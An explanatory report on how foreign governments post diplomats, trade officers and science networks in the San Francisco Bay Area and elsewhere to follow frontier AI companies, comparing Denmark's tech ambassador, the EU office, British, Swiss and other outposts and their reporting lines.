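# Foreign government outposts in technology centres and what they can learn about frontier AI

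## Why governments post officials to technology centres

Many governments keep officials in the foreign regions where companies develop advanced technology, especially the San Francisco Bay Area. Some are diplomats, others promote trade or arrange scientific exchanges, and a few are engineers who test AI models. An outpost is any office or official that a government keeps in a foreign technology centre partly to follow what people are building there. It sends its reports to a home ministry, the department in the sending country that has to act on them. The host country is where the outpost and the companies operate.

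Governments outside the United States post officials to technology centres because their ministers need evidence about frontier AI that is hard to get from home. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that leads to them. A minister may have to decide whether hospitals should rely on an AI model, how fast power companies must repair flaws in their software, or whether a regulator needs new powers. These decisions depend on what the models can do today and what they will probably do by the time a new law takes effect. A few companies hold the best evidence on both points, and most of them have their headquarters within an hour or so of one another in northern California. A minister can regulate what those companies sell domestically but cannot easily call in their engineers.

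### The companies and where they work

The research group Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. At least four of the five run their AI work from the Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where nearly 1,300 people had just learned that the two companies' stock market plans would soon make them multi-millionaires, according to Bowers (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public*. Protesters went to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Katsuyama (2026) in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Meta and Google are further down the peninsula. Until recently, Google split its AI leadership between Mountain View and London, where DeepMind is based. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts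 AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google has now put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who moved to Mountain View in 2026, in charge of AI research and operations. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chairman and remains in London.

"One region" describes fairly well where the decisions are made, but less accurately where the staff work. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing to expand in London and taking record amounts of office space. By contrast, the investor Gil (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, puts 91% of the market value of the world's private AI companies within an hour of San Francisco at the end of 2025. That figure excludes Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, and the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic probably make up a large part of it.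 It is better evidence of where investors' money has gone than of where the researchers are.

### From science attachés to a tech ambassador

Governments sent officials abroad to deal with science long before the computer industry existed. A science attaché is an embassy or consulate official who reports on research and arranges scientific cooperation. Ciferri, in *For Science Attaches, It's Pinstripes, Not Lab Coats*, traces the title to 1898, when the US State Department sent the zoologist Charles Wardell Stiles to its embassy in Berlin. Stiles's work there was really about trade, because he was sent to argue against German barriers to American pork. The attachés whom the US National Research Council sent abroad during the First World War came closer to the modern job. Lisle, in *The Origins, Work, and Legacy of the World War I Science Attachés*, lists their tasks as coordinating research,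 avoiding duplication and relaying information that people at home needed.

The idea returned in July 1945, when Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, submitted a report suggesting that certain US embassies try out scientific attachés (Susser, 2012). Lexow's *The Science Attaché Program*, a secret 1966 article that the CIA later released, describes what followed from the intelligence agencies' side. The State Department set up a science staff in London in 1947 and placed attachés in several embassies from 1951, but had trouble with recruitment and budgets. In 1955 a government commission publicly recommended that the CIA take over scientific intelligence and appoint attachés itself. The eminent scientists whom the State Department hoped to recruit now had reason to fear that a posting would mark them as spies. By 1956 there were no attachés left.

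The US State Department had just decided to try posting science attachés again when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The department appointed seven the next year and had 23, in 17 embassies, by January 1965. By then, about 25 foreign embassies in Washington had science officers. Ciferri's informal survey from the late 1980s found French science diplomats in 35 capitals and six consulates, Soviet ones in 27 capitals and American ones in 24.

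Embassies are in capitals, and Silicon Valley is a long way from Washington. Early foreign government outposts in the Valley included trade and innovation offices, which are publicly funded bodies that help home companies, investors and researchers in a foreign market. IDA Ireland, the Irish state's investment agency, has had a presence in California for more than 40 years. Denmark had an innovation centre in Silicon Valley well before it had an ambassador there. A 2015 evaluation for the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science describes a network of such centres, from Shanghai to São Paulo, inside Danish diplomatic missions. The centres' areas of work were research and education, bringing inventions to market, and attracting investment, but not dealing with technology companies as political powers.

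In 2017 Denmark appointed Casper Klynge as its tech ambassador. A tech ambassador, or tech envoy, is a diplomat assigned to deal with technology companies and technology policy. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* describes Klynge as the first tech ambassador of any country. In a Reuters interview, published by Fortune as *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), he argued that many of the companies had more influence than most nations, and that Denmark needed to understand the effects of fast technical change while promoting its own interests and values. To support the point about influence, the article compared Denmark's annual output of $310 billion with Facebook's market value of $437 billion. The comparison is weak because it sets a year's income against the price of an asset, but Klynge's argument does not depend on it.

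Klynge expected the new embassy to have a core staff of five or six, working alongside the existing innovation centre, according to *As US high tech surges, Silicon Valley becomes a diplomatic outpost* (Johnson, 2017). He was the only Danish ambassador with a global mandate. Industry veterans played the appointment down, rightly pointing out that big technology companies had dealt with governments for years. The appointment was new because a foreign ministry had made the companies themselves a diplomat's main counterpart. Denmark still runs the post, from Copenhagen and Silicon Valley.

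Denmark called its version "techplomacy", but the more common term for dealings between governments and technology companies on policy, security and emerging technology is "tech diplomacy". *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, a 2023 report by Ittelson and Rauchbauer based on interviews with 37 diplomats and company staff, found no agreed definition among academics or practitioners. It also warns that titles such as "tech ambassador" or "consul for tech and innovation" do not follow the usual diplomatic ranks. Governments choose these titles to show companies how seriously they take the work.

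Counts of outposts need the same caution. The consultancy Mind the Bridge found 77 government outposts from 40 countries in California in 2021, about 62 of them (80%) in Silicon Valley. Its 2023 figure for the Bay Area, which Ittelson and Rauchbauer cite, was 63. The 2021 total includes chambers of commerce, and some of those offices may do very little to follow technology.

### The legal basis for watching and reporting

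Observing a foreign country and reporting home about it is an ordinary part of diplomacy. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, counts it among the basic functions of an embassy, which she says have not changed, although the methods of setting up embassies and communicating with them have changed radically. Article 3 of the convention itself, signed in 1961, lists "ascertaining by all lawful means conditions and developments in the receiving State" and reporting on them to the home government among a mission's functions. The article mentions science only later, in a clause on developing economic, cultural and scientific relations, but "conditions and developments" is broad enough to cover an AI laboratory.

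Most of the posts in San Francisco are consulates, which fall under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963. Article 5 allows a consulate to use all lawful means to find out about developments in the "commercial, economic, cultural and scientific life of the receiving State". It may report these to its government and also inform "persons interested", so a consul can brief a company or a university at home as well as a ministry.

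These provisions have limits. "Lawful" excludes stealing a company's secrets. Diplomatic relations rest on mutual consent, as Denza stresses, and a consulate needs the host country's express agreement to open another office in a different town, so the host has considerable say over who comes and where they work. The conventions also bind only states, so they protect an official who asks questions but don't oblige OpenAI or Google to answer. Klynge noted before he took up his post that he would have no letter from the Danish queen to hand to the head of Facebook.

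### Four layers of information

What an official can learn depends on who controls the information. Information about frontier AI can be divided into four layers: published, circulating, company-held and state-restricted.

An official in Nairobi can read published information as soon as an official in Palo Alto can. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI put evidence on its website about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the authors' weekly newsletter, discussed this evidence alongside a more alarming report about Anthropic. However, a company decides which of its own results to publish.

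Circulating information is what people in the field tell each other before it is published, if it ever is. It includes rumours that turn out to be false. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited "people familiar with the matter" in reporting that the three companies planned to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Before the story ran, a ministry could learn of the plan only from those people or someone who talked to them, but afterwards it needed only a subscription. A well-connected local official mostly helps a ministry get this kind of information earlier, which may matter a lot if the ministry has a decision pending and very little if it does not. Some of the information stays unpublished for years. In August 2026, The Straits Times, also relying on unnamed people,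 reported that the split between London and Mountain View had slowed Google's decisions and frustrated its researchers after its two laboratories merged in 2023. Researchers at both sites presumably knew this long before the report.

Company-held information stays inside the firm unless the firm decides to share it. One example is how much computing power each developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That range is about as precise as careful outsiders can get, while OpenAI can look up the actual figure. Company-held information also includes test results for unreleased models. Some governments try to obtain such information through an AI testing institute, a government body whose technical staff test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Its staff may examine a model before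 its release, which is known as pre-release testing, but only if the developer gives them access.

State-restricted information is information the host government withholds from foreigners. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it, for national security reasons, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the order, reportedly after officials had found ways around the models' safeguards, as Chow (2026) explains in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic switched off both models for all users worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

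Two details of that order matter for outposts. It restricted models that Anthropic had released only three days earlier, on the Tuesday of the same week. It also applied based on nationality, not location, so it covered a Danish diplomat in Palo Alto as well as one in Copenhagen.

### Tracking and the other jobs of an outpost

Outposts usually do more than find out what companies are building and report it home. Their staff also promote their country to investors, negotiate with companies and officials, and help firms from home find customers and partners. Keeping up with new technology is one of ten goals that Ittelson and Rauchbauer list for tech diplomacy. Innovation Centre Denmark's *Denmark in Silicon Valley* describes an office that answers to two ministries and works both to attract investment and to spread news of technological trends.

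Officials divide their time among these jobs and can easily neglect tracking, so the size of an outpost is a poor guide to how much tracking it does. Lexow found that the American attachés had enormous freedom to choose their own work. One reported spending all his time helping scientists from the two countries, and another spent most of his arranging exchanges and meetings. Lexow considered the reports they sent home opportunistic and often of no intelligence value. He was judging the programme as a supplier of intelligence, and a university that had gained a research partner through an attaché would have judged it differently. Mixing the jobs may also help with tracking, a possibility Lexow hardly considers. A founder has more reason to meet an official who can introduce an investor or explain a coming regulation than one who only collects information. Klynge made a version of this argument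 in 2017, when he presented his post as a channel that would benefit the companies too.

Lexow also complained about who was sent. A biologist could hardly report on nuclear physics, and might come under suspicion for showing too much interest in it. The similar worry today is that a diplomat with no technical training will struggle to judge what a new model can do. A trade officer may know the investors and founders well but have the same difficulty. A tester from an AI testing institute can judge the model if the company grants access, but may have no standing to raise a policy dispute with the company's leadership. A ministry can also send no one and pay analysts at home to read what the companies publish and try the released models. Governments that agree on the need to follow frontier AI still differ on which of these options to choose.

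## The kinds of outpost and how each is organised

Outposts are easiest to compare by who sends them, whom they report to, how many people work in them and what instructions those people have. Governments readily announce titles and missions but seldom publish staff numbers, so many of the figures below date from 2023 or earlier. The reporting line is usually a better guide to what an outpost does than its title is. An official whose promotion depends on a trade ministry will spend most of the week on trade, even if their title is "tech envoy".

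Mind the Bridge counted 63 government institutions in the Bay Area three years ago, but its count still gives a fair idea of where outposts come from. Ittelson and Rauchbauer put the number from Europe at 43 and from Asia and the Pacific at 14. If those are among the same 63, the other six come from the rest of the world, and Canada, Mexico and Brazil probably account for at least three of them.

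Some of the European posts are very small. Of the 27 EU member states, 24 had a consulate general or an honorary consulate. An honorary consul is usually a local resident who does the job part-time and can help with lost passports, but is unlikely to brief ministers on AI. Sweden, which had relied on an honorary consul, planned to open a consulate general in mid-2023. Other governments had cut back or closed their offices during the pandemic, when many meetings with companies moved online.

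### Ambassadors with a global mandate

Denmark, France and Australia each have an ambassador who covers a subject instead of a country. These ambassadors work for their foreign ministries and can deal with technology companies and other governments anywhere.

Denmark's ambassador runs a single office with staff in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen. In 2023 the California side had a deputy tech ambassador and several career diplomats who advised on different technologies. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the present team as a mix of diplomats, technology specialists, security professionals and policy experts, but gives no total. The closest public figure is the core staff of five or six that Klynge expected in 2017. The team has instructions to represent Denmark in talks with the companies, to influence international rules through the EU, NATO and the UN, and to bring global technology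 trends into Danish policy. The ministry lists seven subjects as daily work, including AI governance, disinformation and quantum technology.

France appointed its first ambassador for digital affairs in 2018. By 2023 its tech diplomacy team had 30 diplomats, plus three technical advisers from the foreign ministry, economy ministry and national cybersecurity agency. That is several times the size of the Danish core staff. However, the French technology officials whom Ittelson and Rauchbauer report as based in San Francisco belong to a separate science office under the embassy in Washington.

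Australia splits the work similarly. Its ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology handles technology and geopolitics worldwide, while in 2023 the consulate general in San Francisco focused on attracting investment in fields such as cybersecurity, farm technology and clean energy.

The split matters for tracking because, in the French and Australian systems, news has to pass from one organisation to another, and somebody has to decide that it is worth passing on. A Danish diplomat who hears something useful in Palo Alto works for the same ambassador as the colleagues in Copenhagen. Several companies told Ittelson and Rauchbauer that they struggle to find the right person in a foreign government, and some credited the Danish model's success partly to its single point of contact.

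### Consuls general who are also tech envoys

It costs less to give the technology job to a consul general who is already in San Francisco. Britain did this with Joe White, whose appointment the government announced in *Joe White appointed HM Consul-General, San Francisco, and Technology Envoy*. The Foreign Office had not combined the two roles before. White had spent 20 years in digital technology as an entrepreneur and venture capital investor. In 2023 the consul general still held the title of tech envoy, and Britain promised in a new strategy to appoint more such envoys elsewhere.

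Britain seems to have since let the title lapse in San Francisco. The official description of the consul general's role, which accompanies the government biography *Tammy Sandhu MBE*, does not mention it. The duties are to lead the consulate, manage relationships in the north-west of the United States, support the ambassador in Washington, and help the trade commissioner promote Britain as a partner in trade, investment and research.

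It is not entirely clear who holds the post now. The government's website named Eleanor Kiloh as consul general in November 2025 and Tammy Sandhu in May 2026. Sandhu is more likely, since her listing is more recent, but an old biography may have stayed online. Both are career diplomats, whereas White came from the industry.

The consul general has a lot of other work. According to *Eleanor Kiloh*, the consulate covers Northern California and six states, including Alaska and Wyoming. Its staff deal with climate, trade and technology policy and help British nationals and companies. The Department for Business and Trade's *US Technology Webinar Series* lists a technology officer at the consulate who builds trade and investment relations between the West Coast and British technology companies. The department has more than 150 staff across North America, according to its undated job advertisement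 *Trade & Investment Officer*. The consul general also has to support the trade commissioner for North America, who is in New York. Alex Milward took up the commissioner's post in August 2026 and is also consul general in New York, according to *Alex Milward*.

British officials in San Francisco therefore serve more than one home ministry. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, as the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. The trade department took over science and innovation and was renamed. The consul general still belongs to the Foreign Office, so a report about a new model must now pass from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office before the people in charge of AI strategy can use it.

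Switzerland uses the same form with a clearer division of labour. The consul general in San Francisco is also tech ambassador, and follows new technologies and their effects on policy. The embassy in Washington handles most regulatory questions. A separate digital ambassador in Bern has a global mandate and heads a division that had five full-time staff in 2023. More than 30 other Swiss embassies and consulates belong to that division's network. Ittelson and Rauchbauer praise the tech ambassador's freedom to take up new subjects, though this deserves a little caution because they prepared their report in partnership with Swissnex, a Swiss government network.

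Other governments have given the envoy's job to a senior official in the consulate. Canada's consul general was also its tech envoy in 2023, while Brazil gave the role to its deputy consul general. Norway's consul general did the work without a special title, with the state agency Innovation Norway. These arrangements give companies a senior contact at little extra cost to the government, but that person has many duties besides AI.

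### The European Union's office

The European Union opened an office in San Francisco on 1 September 2022. The office works under the authority of the EU Delegation in Washington, which is in effect the EU's embassy, and coordinates with headquarters in Brussels, according to *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022) from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. At first the EU's officials shared premises with the Irish consulate.

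Gerard de Graaf has headed the EU Office in San Francisco from the start. He came from the European Commission, where he had overseen work on two large laws regulating technology companies. In November 2026 the office still listed him as its head, with Joanna Smolinska as his deputy. He had a team of five in March 2023, according to *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech* (Wanat, 2023). That is a small staff for an office that represents 27 countries, although it also works with the member states' own consulates.

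The published duties of the EU's officials include reporting to Brussels on technological trends and on policy ideas from the West Coast. They must also explain European regulation to Americans, arrange visits and bring European and Californian organisations together. De Graaf told Wanat that he also wanted to connect European start-ups with American investors. Smolinska's brief covers AI policy, online content moderation and the openness of digital markets, according to INSEAD's *Joanna Smolinska*.

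Most of the work outsiders can see is events. *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024), an archive kept by the EU Delegation to the United States, lists public sessions on AI governance in April 2023, the EU's AI Act in December 2023 and international AI safety in November 2024. In November 2025 the officials helped put on a film festival that drew more than 1,000 people. In the first half of 2026 they hosted a European commissioner, the president of the European Parliament, discussions on digital competition and cybersecurity, and several days of Europe Day celebrations. Their reports to Brussels are not on the website, so outsiders cannot tell how much time is left for following AI companies. If the team is still close to its 2023 size, a week spent on a senior visitor would take up a noticeable share of its capacity.

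### Joint offices and science networks

Austria's diplomats and trade officials in San Francisco share one office, Open Austria. The foreign ministry, the foreign trade organisation of the Chamber of Commerce and the Austrian Business Agency run this consulate together. In 2023 the consul held the title of tech envoy and co-directed the office with the trade commissioner. They were jointly responsible for tech diplomacy, helping Austrian business and promoting investment in Austria. Ittelson and Rauchbauer could cite no published staff total. Sharing an office saves rent and lets a diplomat use the trade side's contacts with founders and investors, but the staff must satisfy three parent organisations, only one of which is mainly concerned with foreign policy.

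Science networks grew out of the work of science attachés, and their main contacts are researchers. Swissnex is an initiative of Switzerland's State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation, and is part of a wider network that the Swiss foreign ministry manages. In 2023 it had six offices, including one in San Francisco, supported by 20 science counsellors in Swiss embassies. It has public and private funding, and local staff develop many of its projects without waiting for instructions from Bern. Switzerland therefore has two posts in San Francisco under different departments. The tech ambassador at the consulate talks to companies about policy, while Swissnex staff arrange events and programmes on research and innovation.

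The French Office for Science and Technology is part of the embassy in Washington and has branches in six consulates. In 2023 it had 24 staff across the United States, including professors and researchers. Its main task was to promote French science, but it also had instructions to observe developments in American laboratories and research institutes. Few other outposts have such direct instructions to watch what people are building. The instructions were better suited to a time when universities led the field than to frontier AI, where companies do most of the leading work.

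The San Francisco branch's size also limits it. It had an attaché, a deputy and a logistics manager, which left two people to cover AI, robotics, quantum computing, blockchain and Web3 (a proposed version of the internet that would run on blockchains). If they split their time equally among these subjects, AI would have had less than half of one person's time. They may well have given it more since then.

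South Korea links its science official's work more closely to business. A science attaché leads an office for science, information technology and economic affairs inside the consulate general, and the staff also help Korean companies enter the American market.

### Landing pads and other trade programmes

A landing pad is a programme that gives a country's start-ups a first base in a foreign market. Australia's landing pad in San Francisco belongs to the Australian Trade and Investment Commission (Austrade), the government's agency for promoting trade, investment and education. Its staff introduce Australian founders to people in the region and report through Austrade.

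Austrade's officials also research American markets for Australian companies. In 2023 they covered subjects including farm technology, mining, defence and medical devices, but AI was not listed separately. These officials may still learn a good deal about AI, because founders talk about which models they use and what those models get wrong. But they report to the trade agency, where nobody has a particular reason to forward the information to the officials who write AI policy.

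Canada and Ireland run similar programmes alongside their consulates. Japan's trade organisation, JETRO, and its agency for new energy and industrial technology, NEDO, both work in the Bay Area under the economy ministry. The Japanese government can also draw on Japanese companies, which had more than 80 innovation offices in the region, more than companies from any other country, partly to gather information. These offices belong to private firms, so they are not outposts in the sense used here, but a Japanese official with good business contacts may learn more from them than from a larger consulate.

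### The technical branch that Britain planned

Diplomats and trade officers staff nearly all of these posts. In May 2024 the UK's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), proposed to send technical staff instead. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced a San Francisco office that would work closely with the US government and help the institute recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* added that the office was also meant to build better relations with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers at the time and planned to open the office that summer.

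A general election brought in a new government in July. In August Coulter, reporting for Reuters, cited one unnamed source close to the science department who claimed that ministers were considering scrapping the office. The source thought cutting back on AI safety was an easy way for the Labour government to look different from its Conservative predecessor. The government did not cut back the institute, which by 2026 had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in the July reorganisation.

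The AI Security Institute's San Francisco branch probably never opened. In November 2026, the institute's *Careers* page offered staff a place in central London or in government offices in six other British cities, along with occasional remote work abroad. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists ten achievements and does not mention an American office among them. It does report that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has closer working relations with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute evidently gained considerable access to the companies from London. A Californian branch might have improved that access or made recruitment easier, but the testing did not depend on it.

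### Which countries are missing, and what a post costs

Poorer countries have very few outposts in the Bay Area. In 2023, Ittelson and Rauchbauer found low- and middle-income countries, especially those of the Global South, "largely underrepresented" there. At the time, Senegal, Pakistan, Guatemala and Chile were considering posts. India already had business, academic and investment ties in the region and wanted to extend them.

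Cost is part of the explanation. Coulter put the expected pay of the British institute's San Francisco staff at more than $100,000 each. At that rate, a team of five would cost at least half a million dollars a year before rent, travel and housing. This is a minor expense for a rich country, but a small foreign ministry may have to close an embassy elsewhere to afford it, and the benefit is hard to show to a parliament. Technical staff are the hardest to afford because AI companies in the same city compete to hire them.

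Governments have found several ways to spend less. Brazil has placed science and technology sections in 55 of its embassies and consulates, and its envoy in San Francisco is a deputy consul general. This suggests that a middle-income country can afford some presence if it adds the task to existing jobs. The EU saved money at first by sharing Ireland's offices.

Small posts can also share the work of meeting companies. In 2021 Open Austria launched the Tech Diplomacy Playground, a group where diplomats in Silicon Valley compare methods and meet people from the private sector. Norway's consulate later helped to lead it. Denmark and Australia hold an annual Cyber and Tech Retreat, where officials from more than 30 countries now talk privately with companies and academics. A government with no outpost can send someone to the retreat for a few days. That official will come home with some contacts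 and a sense of what worries other governments, but will miss the months between meetings, when most of the news arrives.

Ittelson and Rauchbauer warn that the present imbalance lets richer countries decide which subjects diplomats raise with the companies. They suggest opening existing structures to small and developing countries. A shared office for tracking AI would probably work best for countries with similar needs. A ministry that wants to know how well a model handles Wolof, for example, might get little help from colleagues whose main interest is European competition law.

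### Posts in other technology centres

Bengaluru is the centre of India's technology industry and, like San Francisco, is far from the capital, where the embassies are. The Netherlands, France, Canada, Japan, Germany and Switzerland all had a presence in Bengaluru by 2023, and Australia planned to open a consulate general there that year. The city's many engineers and fast-growing technology industry attract these governments. An official there can learn a lot about how companies use AI, but less about the most advanced models, which developers mostly build elsewhere.

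Foreign embassies in London are already in the same city as Google DeepMind and the growing offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, so an ambassador can assign a science or economic officer to follow them without opening a new outpost. Governments can also deal directly with the testers at the AI Security Institute in London. When Britain and Canada agreed in May 2024 that their institutes would work together, they included routes for secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another. A Canadian engineer on secondment in London would work beside people who test models before release, which is closer access than a diplomat at a consulate in San Francisco would usually get. The engineer would still need permission to send home what the companies had shared with Britain in confidence.

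Beijing resembles London in this respect. It had 173 embassies in 2023 and is home to Zhongguancun, often called China's Silicon Valley. Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, and Tencent and Huawei have theirs in Shenzhen, although Ittelson and Rauchbauer mistakenly place all three in Zhongguancun. An embassy officer can easily visit companies and universities in Beijing but has to travel more than 1,000 kilometres to reach either of the other cities.

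Western governments say little in public about who follows Chinese AI companies for them in China. Ordinary embassy staff do most of this work. By 2023, for instance, the United States had chosen to put experts on digital issues in its existing embassies and consulates instead of appointing separate tech diplomats abroad, and China had done the same.

Denmark tried a more visible approach. In 2023 its tech ambassador had a third office, in Beijing, but the foreign ministry and the *Organisation chart* of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador now list only Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. The Danish embassy in Beijing may still have someone who follows technology, but no one there is listed as part of the tech ambassador's team. Either way, Denmark has given up the one arrangement that put officials near both the American and the Chinese companies under the same ambassador.

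The table compares the seven forms of outpost in the Bay Area by the same four facts.

| Form and examples | Who sends it | Whom it reports to | Staff | Main instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambassador with a global mandate (Denmark, France, Australia) | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry | Denmark: core of five or six planned in 2017. France: 30 diplomats in the whole team in 2023 | Deal with companies, influence international rules, advise on policy at home |
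| Consul general as tech envoy (UK until at least 2023, Switzerland) | Foreign ministry | UK: embassy in Washington. Switzerland: foreign ministry, in contact with the embassy | No public figure for technology staff | Run the consulate, keep up contacts with companies, follow technology policy |
| Supranational office (EU) | European External Action Service | EU Delegation in Washington, in coordination with Brussels | Five in 2023 | Explain EU rules, report on technology trends, arrange visits and events |
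| Joint office (Open Austria) | Foreign ministry, Chamber of Commerce and Austrian Business Agency | All three | No public figure | Tech diplomacy, help for Austrian companies, investment in Austria |
| Science network (Swissnex, French Office for Science and Technology) | Switzerland: education and research secretariat. France: embassy in Washington | The same bodies | Swissnex: six offices worldwide in 2023. France: 24 across the US in 2023, three of them in San Francisco | Build research links, promote science from home. France also observes American laboratories |
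| Start-up landing pad (Australia) | Austrade | Austrade | No public figure | Help start-ups from home to enter the market |
| Technical branch (UK AI Security Institute) | Science department, under the 2024 plan | The institute in London | Probably none, as the branch seems never to have opened | Work with the US government and AI companies, recruit researchers |

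## The case for resident tech diplomats

A government keeps an embassy in a foreign capital because people there make decisions that affect its own citizens. Denmark, the European Union and their supporters think the same reasoning now applies to a few company headquarters in California. They want a diplomat who lives nearby, is known to the companies, and hears about changes early enough for a minister to respond.

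### Why a company might need an ambassador

Anders Samuelsen, the foreign minister who announced Denmark's post in January 2017, argued that companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft affected Denmark as much as entire countries did, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*. Danish officials have since supported this broad claim with examples. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's current strategy, *Udenrigsministeriets strategi for teknologisk diplomati* (2024), gives the example of a private company owner deciding whether Ukrainian troops at the front have internet access. Another example is cybersecurity, where companies are often the first to notice an attack and may know as much about its technical details as a large intelligence service.

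Companies make decisions that matter for security and public life, often before any law requires them to tell a foreign government, and a minister may want to know about those decisions earlier. That is enough for the Danish argument, even though the comparison between companies and states is weak. A company has no territory and no duty to receive an ambassador, and it has to obey European law when it sells in Europe.

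Supporters want a standing post because relationships with companies take years to build. A ministry that first contacts a company during a crisis has to start with whoever answers general enquiries. A diplomat who has dealt with the company for two years knows which employee handles elections and which handles security flaws, and those employees know the diplomat. Gerard de Graaf, the head of the EU office in San Francisco, similarly said in an EU Cyber Direct interview, *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, that regular meetings between EU and American officials had taught each side whom to call to avoid surprises.

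The argument most relevant to frontier AI is that resident diplomats hear things early. In HuffPost, an early supporter of the Danish project wanted embassies to act as "satellite outposts" that feed information into policy at home. Casper Klynge, the first tech ambassador, hoped to help prepare Danes "for what's coming their way", according to GovInsider's *Meet the world's first Tech Ambassador*. Both aims depend on circulating information.

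De Graaf calls his staff "the eyes and ears of the EU on the ground", and gives practical reasons for having them there. Brussels is more than 9,000 kilometres from California and nine hours ahead, so the Californian working day begins as the Belgian one ends. An official in Brussels can stay late for a video call but can't attend the dinner afterwards. California also makes laws that other American states copy, and de Graaf's staff keep in touch with the state legislature in Sacramento. Someone who knows the legislators can guess which parts of a bill will survive, which is hard to judge from the text available online.

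### How a conversation becomes a report

Neither Denmark nor the EU publishes the reports its diplomats send home. The clearest description of how the staff produce them is a 2026 job advertisement from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador for a tech adviser in Palo Alto. The adviser will follow online platforms and "hyperscalers", the companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing power. The subjects include AI, online safety, data centres and Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

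The adviser starts by following public company announcements and new laws in the United States and Europe, including the EU's laws on digital markets and online services. A colleague in Copenhagen could do this just as well, but the adviser learns from it what to ask in meetings.

The adviser also has to build and maintain relations with companies, policymakers and independent experts. De Graaf found that he could gather the big technology companies in one room in Brussels, but not in San Francisco, where they dislike talking in front of competitors. His office therefore meets them one at a time. This takes longer, but a diplomat who asks several competitors the same question separately can compare their answers.

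Some of what the companies say in these meetings reaches the capital anyway. When they cut jobs after the pandemic, most assured de Graaf's office that they would protect their safety and security teams as far as possible. They told policymakers in Brussels the same thing, so the local office probably added little in that case.

Events let diplomats meet people they would not otherwise meet. The EU's public discussion series, "Brussels to the Bay", is mainly meant to explain European policy. But the EU Office in San Francisco also has the stated purpose of gathering local views for EU policymaking, and people in the audience who dislike a European rule will usually explain their objections.

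Executives who have no time for an adviser may well meet a visiting senior politician. When Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, visited San Francisco in May 2026, she met senior executives from major American technology companies, as well as investors and researchers. She also met about 100 Europeans who work in the region's technology industry, many of whom named access to finance and Europe's fragmented market as their main problems. Local staff normally prepare such visits, sit in on the meetings and follow up with the people the visitor met.

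Finally, the adviser has to write reports that a busy official in Copenhagen will read. The Danish office wants analyses and diplomatic cables (formal messages from a post to its ministry) that turn technical and legal developments into "politically relevant insights". These go to the foreign ministry and other Danish authorities that need them. The EU office has a similar duty to report technological trends to Brussels.

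Suppose a policy manager at an AI company mentions over coffee that its next model will reach Europe several months late. The remark alone is gossip, and most of the value comes from the adviser's follow-up work. The adviser asks two other companies whether they plan the same, checks with the embassy in Washington, and works out which European rule could be the reason. The resulting cable might take a page to explain what the company plans, how sure the adviser is, which Danish users would notice, and whom the minister could call.

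The adviser will probably not be able to judge the model itself, because familiarity with AI is desirable but not required. Applicants need at least three years' experience in a field such as technology policy, diplomacy, national security or research.

Diplomats also have a message to deliver, which can bias their reports. De Graaf described the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights as a "carbon copy" of the EU's AI Act, apart from being voluntary. But companies care most about whether rules are binding. An official whose job includes explaining European rules may be a little too ready to conclude that others are adopting them.

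### What Denmark set out to achieve

Denmark, unusually, has published targets for its tech diplomats. It set 21 for 2021 to 2023, and the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador now lists them as results on its web pages *Responsibility*, *Democracy* and *Security*.

Only one target covers reporting, and it required the office to contribute to Denmark's digital policy with at least ten reports or analyses a year on significant questions of technology policy. That is less than one a month from an office with staff on two continents, so it presumably leaves out routine cables. The target measures only the number of reports, so ten competent summaries of the American press would have met it. It does not measure whether the reports reached Copenhagen before the news did, proved correct, or changed any decisions.

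The most demanding target was to change the conduct of major technology companies in at least five specific cases that Danish authorities had raised. An outsider cannot check this from the list, which doesn't name the companies or the changes they made. Other targets included ten openings for exports or investment, security talks between the industry and at least 20 like-minded countries, and a dialogue with the five social media platforms that Danish children use most. Nine of the 21 targets include the word "contributed", which makes them very hard to fail.

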